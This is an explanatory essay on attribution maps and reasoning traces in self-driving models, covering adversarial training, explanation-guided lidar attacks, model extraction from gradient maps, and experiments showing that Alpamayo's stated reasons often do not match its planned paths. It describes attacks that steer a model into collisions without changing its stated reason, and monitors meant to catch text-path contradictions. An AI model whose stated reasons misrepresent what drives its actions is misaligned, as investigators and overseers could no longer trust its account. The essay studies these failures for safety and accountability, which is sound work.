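Work on adversarial training suggests that attacks can help make networks easier to explain, whereas the experiments above suggest only conflict between attacks and explanations. In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to get the altered image right. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the gradients of networks trained this way traced edges and other features that humans recognise, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

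They explain the difference with a simple model. One input matches the right answer 95% of the time, and a great many others are each barely related to the answer. An ordinary classifier can be over 99% accurate by averaging the weak inputs, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can reverse their combined effect and reduce accuracy to below 1%. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak inputs and rely on the strong one, so it is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Its map then shows one important input instead of thousands of faint ones.

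Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found an exact relationship for the simplest linear classifiers. If x is the image and g the gradient, the smallest change that reverses the decision has this size:

|x · g| ÷ ‖g‖

For a two-pixel image with values (3, 4), a classifier with slopes (1, 0) gives 3. A classifier with slopes (0.6, 0.8) gives 5, the highest possible value, because its slopes point in the same direction as the image. Such a classifier is harder to fool when its map looks more like the image.

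In deep networks, the relationship held on average but not for every image. Etmann and colleagues also warn against treating resemblance as understanding. A black area of an image adds nothing to x · g, even if the network relies on something being absent there. This matters for self-driving cars because an empty stretch of road is a good reason to keep driving.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) explains why the maps also highlight fewer pixels. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the score can shift by roughly ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. Training against that attack reduces the sum, which tends to leave a few large slopes and many near zero. The proof covers two-layer networks in the limit of infinite data, infinite width and ε approaching zero. Driving networks are much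 deeper, so the proof helps explain the effect but doesn't guarantee it in a car.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) confirmed that adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable when noise was added to the images, but found that it also made them less stable relative to small changes in the network's output. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the measure of this instability rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Adding a blurring step inside the network lowered it only to 2.54, though it helped more on pictures of clothing. The study's 65 participants rated maps from networks with the blurring step as more trustworthy, but as Omeiza's experiment with captions showed, ratings are a poor measure of how much people learn.

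More robustness doesn't always give better maps. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that gradients matched human perception best at an intermediate level of robustness and less well beyond it. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) may be the most relevant to driving, because it found clearer gradients in robust models that label every pixel of a scene, as some driving systems do.

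### What robust training costs

The table gives the accuracy of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet. The two teams used attacks of different strengths, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| Test | Normal images: ordinary network | Normal images: robust network | Attacked images: ordinary network | Attacked images: robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
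| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10, changes up to 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0% | 41.9% |
| Bhusal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 4.8% | 54.3% |
| Bhusal and colleagues, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 1.6% | 12.2% |

In the second row, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 23% of the images. In the first row, the threshold is about 4%. Real attacks on cars are surely much rarer than that. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, although an attacker would choose a moment when a mistake is dangerous. Even so, a carmaker that used the second row's robust network would be accepting frequent ordinary errors to reduce a rare danger. Mild robust training is easier to justify, and it may also be enough to produce clearer maps.

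Training also takes much more computing. Bhusal and colleagues used 20 or 40 steps to search for the worst change to each batch of images. Each step needs roughly one forward and one backward pass, so training took about 21 to 41 times as much computing as usual. The company does this extra computing before the car goes on sale. The finished network is the same size and runs just as fast, so this kind of defence doesn't reduce the time available in the car for explanation software to run.

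### Using a map to spot an attack

If a car drove through a stop sign, and the map of what influenced its decision is concentrated on a sticker, the investigator has a good idea of where to look. But a normal-looking map wouldn't rule out an attack. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the image changes that most affected the map with those that most affected the prediction, and found that the two could be nearly unrelated. An attacker may therefore be able to cause a wrong prediction without changing the map much. An attacker who expected investigators to check the map could also design the attack to keep it looking normal.

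*AD²* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signs of tampering in the camera images of an end-to-end driving model, without using explanations. Its results in the CARLA simulator were promising, but it was tested against attackers who didn't know about it, and it's still unclear whether it can run in real time on a car.

Hidden objects are harder to catch because there may be no detection to explain. You et al. reimplemented an earlier method that looks for the "shadow" an object leaves in lidar data, and it raised false alarms in 4,561 of 7,481 ordinary scenes. A car could not brake for that many alarms, but an investigator examining a single crash could check each one against the camera images.

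### What a map gives an attacker

You et al. provide the clearest evidence that explanations can help attackers. They combined attribution maps from thousands of recorded driving scenes to find the parts of a car or pedestrian that lidar detectors rely on most. Altering only those parts of the recordings hid 96.6% of cars in one dataset, compared with 73% to 78% for simulated versions of two earlier attacks under the same limit on alterations. For pedestrians, the figures were 97% and about 74%. They fired no lasers, so these figures don't measure how often the attacks would succeed on the road.

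Keeping a car's own maps secret would not have prevented this. Attacks guided by one detector's maps hid 94.8% of cars from a second detector, compared with 88.1% for attacks guided by the second detector's own maps. An attacker could therefore study a public detector instead. Both detectors were well-known research models tested on the same dataset, and a company's private system may differ more. But secrecy looks like a weak defence when different detectors depend on the same parts of an object. The company could use the maps to find and reduce that dependence, and You and colleagues suggest training detectors to rely on more parts of the object.

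Secrecy is more useful against copying a model. For a linear model with output w · x + b, a single gradient map gives all the weights w, leaving only b unknown. Many deep networks are linear within small regions of the input space, so each full map gives the exact slopes for one region. For a colour image of 1920 × 1080 pixels, that is about 6.2 million numbers, compared with a single score from an ordinary query. A public service that returned unlimited maps could leak a company's model much faster than one that returned only decisions.

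A crash investigator might examine 140 images from one event and publish the importance of each object instead of each pixel, which would reveal too little to copy the model. A court or regulator could also let independent experts compute full pixel maps on a computer that the company can't monitor and the experts can't take the model from.

### Explaining the decision after the crash

Explanations computed after the crash don't compete with the car's other software for time and processors. Investigators can spend hours on Shapley values or compare several smoothed maps. The car also doesn't need a live explanation service that attackers could query.

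The conflict over storage gets somewhat worse because the saved input has to be exact. Compressing video can change pixel values by several levels, and random changes of up to 8 levels were enough to replace most of the pixels marked as important in Ghorbani and colleagues' maps. A map made from compressed video may therefore differ from one made from the images the network received. Suppose a car's network receives images from eight cameras ten times a second, each reduced to 640 × 360 pixels. Saving 14 seconds of these images without compression takes about 0.8 GB, which is seven times as much as the compressed video but still practical for a crash.

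As with replay, investigators also need the exact software version, including the code that resizes images and any memory the network carries from one moment to the next. The company can keep one copy of each release, and the car can save a 32-byte hash in its signed log to show which release was running. That would stop the company from handing over a cleaner model after the crash, but it would not expose a disguise that was already in the model while the car was driving.

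Waiting until after the crash doesn't correct false sensor data either, so if a laser hid a pedestrian from the lidar, a map can't show the pedestrian. Waiting also doesn't avoid the loss of accuracy from robust training, because the company has to decide whether to accept that loss long before any crash.

An attribution map is therefore better as a lead than as proof. If it highlights the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, investigators can test whether those lights affected the self-driving car's decision by removing them in a realistic replay.

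## Driving models that state their reasons

An attribution map shows which parts of an image mattered, but an investigator still has to work out why. Some newer driving models also write a reasoning trace, which puts the reason in words. These are called vision-language-action models because one system takes in images, generates text and plans the car's motion. An investigator or juror could read the trace straight from the log. A wrong trace could do more damage than a wrong map because it is much easier to believe.

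*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design and training of the best-documented model of this kind, made by the chipmaker NVIDIA. In January, NVIDIA (2026) announced a public version, Alpamayo 1, for other developers to adapt. Alpamayo 1.5 followed, and then Alpamayo 2 Super, which is more than three times as large and became available in August, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. In November, the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reported on another successor, Alpamayo 2 Edge, in *英伟达博客发声*. The outside tests described below covered Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, so the newer models may do better or worse.

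### From camera images to a reason and a path

Alpamayo-R1 works in four steps:

1. An encoder divides each camera image into patches and converts them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 × 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. A language model takes in these tokens, the car's recent motion and any route instructions.
3. The language model writes the reasoning trace one token at a time. Here a token is a word or part of a word.
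4. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them into an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Simple equations of motion turn these into a path.

The fourth step matters most to an investigator, because the action expert uses the images and the car's motion as well as the trace:

path = f(images, motion, reason)

The images can therefore affect the path directly, not only through the words. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines the strictest kind of faithfulness as a chain in which each step depends only on the one before it, so that the stated decision alone would determine the path. NVIDIA didn't build Alpamayo-R1 that way, and a sentence or two could hardly specify the exact curve of a road. A more realistic standard is that the trace should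 name whatever made the difference between, say, braking and carrying on.

### Learning reasons from recorded drives

NVIDIA found that existing collections of driving explanations contained vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant remarks about the weather, and causes that became visible only after the driver had acted. For its own collection of 700,000 video segments, Chain of Causation, it split the labelling into two steps to keep out causes that appeared too late. A labeller first watches the 2 seconds before a decision and lists everything that might have influenced it. The labeller then watches the next 6 seconds, picks the driver's decision (such as yielding or changing lanes) from a fixed list, and writes a reason using only the causes already listed.

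The labelling rules favour the most immediate cause. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the label should name the car ahead and not the light. This keeps the reasons short, but an investigator shouldn't assume that a trace lists everything that contributed.

People labelled or checked about a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. An AI judge that agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time scored these labels more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form explanations.

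Even good labels are an observer's guesses about why a driver acted. Alpamayo learns from them to write the reason a sensible observer would give in the same situation. This stage of training doesn't check whether that reason produced Alpamayo's own path.

### Rewarding agreement between the words and the path

NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to try to connect a model's stated reason to the path it plans. The model produces several answers, and training favours those that score best. An AI judge grades the reason from 0 to 5 against a reference. A separate program converts the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and extracts the intended action from the stated reason. The consistency score is 1 if the planned and stated actions match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A third score rewards paths that are safe, smooth and close to the human driver's.

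The table gives NVIDIA's results for a small version of the model. Path error is the average distance from the path the human driver took.

| Training | Path error | Reason grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
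| Plus reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for the quality of its stated reasons, the reasons improved but matched the model's path less often. A trace can therefore sound convincing without matching the path. Rewarding consistency corrected this, but even in the best version, the reasons still contradicted the path in about one case in seven.

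The consistency score also can't show what caused the path. A model that brakes for the lights of the car ahead but gives a pedestrian as its reason still gets a perfect score, because the text and the path both involve braking. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even their own, more detailed checks can't prove that the model used a consistent trace.

### Whether reasoning improves the driving

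Developers value reasoning mainly for rare situations, where a model has few human examples to imitate. NVIDIA compared versions of a model trained with and without reasons. Training with reasons reduced the path error by 12% on difficult recorded scenes, from 0.99 m to 0.87 m, and by about 5% on more ordinary scenes. These figures understate every version's error because they use the best of six proposed paths, while a car can follow only one and may not choose the best.

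In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the version that states its reasons left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for the version that doesn't. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention, but doesn't report how far it went.

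Good simulated driving doesn't seem to require a large reasoning model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model that is less than a hundredth the size of Alpamayo 1 and took under a day to train on one eight-processor machine. The model scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. The models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

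Better driving also doesn't always come with better reasons. Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, had a reviewer compare Alpamayo's reasons before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The path often improved even when the reason stayed the same or got worse.

### What forty tokens cost

NVIDIA timed Alpamayo-R1 on a powerful graphics card, the RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell. Encoding the images took 3.4 ms, processing the input 16.5 ms and producing the path 8.8 ms, or 28.7 ms in all. A 40-token trace took another 70 ms, which is 1.75 ms per token. For a trace of n tokens:

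total time = 28.7 ms + 1.75 ms × n

The table assumes that a token is about three-quarters of a word and that the car is travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph).

| Tokens | Words | Total time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29 ms | 0.4 m |
| 20 | 15 | 64 ms | 0.9 m |
| 40 | 30 | 99 ms | 1.3 m |
| 80 | 60 | 169 ms | 2.3 m |

A time budget of 100 ms therefore allows 40 tokens, with about 1 ms to spare. The explanation adds little distance but takes up more than two-thirds of the total time. Only 12 tokens would fit if the car also had to wait 50 ms for a check against sensor spoofing, or if its computer were half as fast. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about fitting such models into the computer a car can carry.

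### Saving time at the expense of the record

The simplest way to save time is to shorten the trace. Halving it to 20 tokens saves 35 ms but leaves the model less room to mention a second cause or explain why it rejected another manoeuvre. NVIDIA also tested a version that named only simple actions, such as braking gently, without giving reasons. On difficult scenes its path error was 0.93 m, about halfway between the version that gave full reasons and the one that stated neither actions nor reasons. An investigator would learn little from a record of those actions beyond what the path already showed.

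A car could also run a fast planner that doesn't write reasons alongside a slower one that does. The fast planner could respond in about 29 ms, while the sl  ower one updated its reason, say, twice a second. The car could then brake for something the latest reason didn't cover. At 13.4 m/s it would travel up to 6.7 m between reasons, so the log would have to show which images each reason was based on. Otherwise an investigator might match a braking command with a reason written for an earlier scene.

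Another option is for a model to write reasons only when a scene seems difficult. NVIDIA's paper mentions AdaThinkDrive, which was trained to do this, and lists the idea as future work for Alpamayo. If one scene in ten needed a 40-token trace, the average time would fall from 99 ms to about 36 ms. Difficult scenes would still take 99 ms, so the car would need the same spare capacity. The record would also be missing in some of the worst cases, because a model that overlooks a pedestrian may treat the scene as easy and write nothing.

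Developers can instead train a small model to imitate a large one. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis* describes Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for compact models that run in the car. The compact model can keep the full-length trace and still be faster. But it may copy the teacher's explanations more closely than it copies how the teacher chooses a path, so developers would have to test its traces separately.

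### Changing the words to see if the path changes

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their reasons while leaving the images alone. Rewording a sentence can shift the path slightly even if the meaning stays the same, so the researchers subtracted that effect:

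effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change after a harmless paraphrase

They also blanked the cameras to measure how far the path moved. The table gives the average change in metres for three of the models on the same set of real driving events. Alpamayo 1 was trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
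|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Use a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate it using a fixed template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA, a model from another group, responded more to the presence of text than to its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning, but its largest response was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting its reason made almost no difference, so on most of these roads it could apparently have produced much the same path without writing anything.

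Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons are weakly coupled to the driving. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and a weak response to false text can be good. If someone changes a trace to say the road is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still stop. If the driving always followed the trace, investigators would have a more faithful explanation, but an attacker who could change the trace could steer the car.

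The researchers also checked whether a stated move to the left or right matched where the path ended. AutoVLA's matched in 66 of 74 scenes, although editing its words had shown that their meaning hardly affected the path. Its reasons can therefore match its driving without causing it. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The test may undercount Alpamayo's matches, because a car that moves left around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane, or on a right-hand bend, by the end of the path.

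In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path didn't change at all. They tried this on only one scene, so their larger experiment is stronger evidence. In it, they asked 13 models thousands of questions about causes in traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The models that answered best did not predict paths most accurately. The correlation between the two was −0.1, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

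### Removing the pedestrian from the images

A reasoning trace can be right about why the car braked even if the text had no effect on the braking. The model may brake because it detects a pedestrian in the images, while the text separately and correctly reports the pedestrian. An investigator mostly wants to know whether the pedestrian affected the braking, and editing the text doesn't test that.

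Manalu and colleagues therefore also removed the object named in the trace from the camera images, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the models again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, and for 164 and 104 with the other two models. None of the new traces cited the removed object. This is encouraging because it suggests that when a trace mentions a pedestrian, the model was responding to something in the images.

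The path was less reliable. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason for moving right. Without the truck, the trace described a move to the left for another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. An investigator who had only the first trace would probably have blamed the truck.

Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded properly to the hazard in its stated reasons in 17% of cases and in its path in 15%, but in both together in under 5%. In one scene, it wrote that the car would yield to a cyclist but planned a path that steered without slowing down. The researchers trained another model with rewards for consistency at several stages of its reasoning, and it responded properly in both its reasons and its path in 7.6% of cases. That is a difference of only about two scenes, and the artificial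 images may have made every model perform worse.

### When one sentence fits opposite actions

Even an accurate trace may be too general to explain much. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected Alpamayo's reasons for 1,181 driving clips and found only 258 different sentences. The most common sentence, about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips, with planned paths ranging from 10 m to 208 m. More than a third of all the clips shared a reason with a clip that had the opposite outcome, where one car stopped and the other didn't.

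Another language model, given only the reasons, predicted whether the car would stop within 6.4 seconds and was right 84% of the time. Always predicting that the car would keep going would have been right 76% of the time, because only about a quarter of the planned paths ended in a stop. The reasons do carry information about whether the car would stop, but less than the 84% suggests.

This would be a serious limitation if the car had hit a stopped car from behind. A trace about keeping a distance would suggest that the model had detected the car ahead, but investigators would need the planned speeds to work out why it braked too little.

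### Misleading text and images

An attacker can exploit the loose link between a model's stated reason and the path it chooses. Feng and colleagues showed that subtle changes to the camera images can turn a safe path into one that leads to a collision, without changing the stated reason. Earlier attacks altered the reasoning and left signs of this in the text, but an investigator who had only the text would find no sign of the newer kind. Feng and colleagues edited digital images with full knowledge of the model, so such an attack would be much harder on a real road.

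Text can mislead these models too. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) garbled the written instructions given to Alpamayo, as a poor speech-recognition system might. This often changed the reasons, the path or both, and caused more collisions in simulation. Changes in the reasons were only weakly related to changes in the path, so the stated reason wasn't a reliable sign of whether the path was safe. Simple filtering of the text prevented much of the harm.

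Some of the garbled instructions made the trace much longer, and others suppressed it entirely. By the formula above, doubling a 40-token trace would raise the total time from 99 ms to 169 ms. A fixed limit on length would keep the car within its time budget but might cut off the part of the reason an investigator needed. Manalu and colleagues' deletion test showed that the car could still produce a path without a trace, so a missing trace need not stop it from braking.

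A monitor could look for contradictions between the model's text and its planned path while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this approach and explains that it is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. To check whether a path matches a stated plan to yield to a cyclist, the monitor needs the cyclist's position and a definition of how much room counts as yielding. It could catch a path that keeps going when the stated plan is to stop. It would be much less likely to catch a contradiction when the plan is to keep a distance, because both braking and carrying on fit that description. The car would still need a separate check of the path against nearby obstacles.

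### Using a trace after a crash

NVIDIA presents readable reasons as a way to check the model while it drives and to understand its decisions. It has said that developers can "inspect, validate and trust" Alpamayo's decisions and that the model's traces "mirror human thought processes". Developers can inspect the text, and it may help them find faults in training, but the experiments don't support trusting it as an account of why the model acted. The critics' worry about plausible but misleading text is well founded for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, although training for consistency can reduce the problem.

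Investigators of the crashes in Tempe, Key Largo and San Francisco worked from software logs, video and testimony, and their accounts don't rely on a reasoning trace. It is unclear whether any other official investigation has used one. The UN's new recorder apparently doesn't have to store one, although traces would need little storage. At 4 bytes per token and ten traces a second, 14 seconds of 40-token traces take up about 22 kB.

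An investigator who has a trace could test it by replaying the saved images through the same software, first with the reason changed and then with the named object removed. Suppose the trace says that the car slowed for a pedestrian:

| Reason changed, pedestrian still there | Pedestrian removed, new reason generated | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Car still slows | Car no longer slows | The pedestrian mattered, but the words didn't |
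| Car no longer slows | Car no longer slows | The pedestrian mattered, and the words affected the path |
| Car still slows | Car still slows | Something else was enough to slow the car |

Alpamayo starts each path from random numbers, so the investigator would have to reuse the original numbers or repeat each test several times. The log should also include any text instructions exactly as the model received them, because otherwise a replay could leave out the misspelled words that changed the path.
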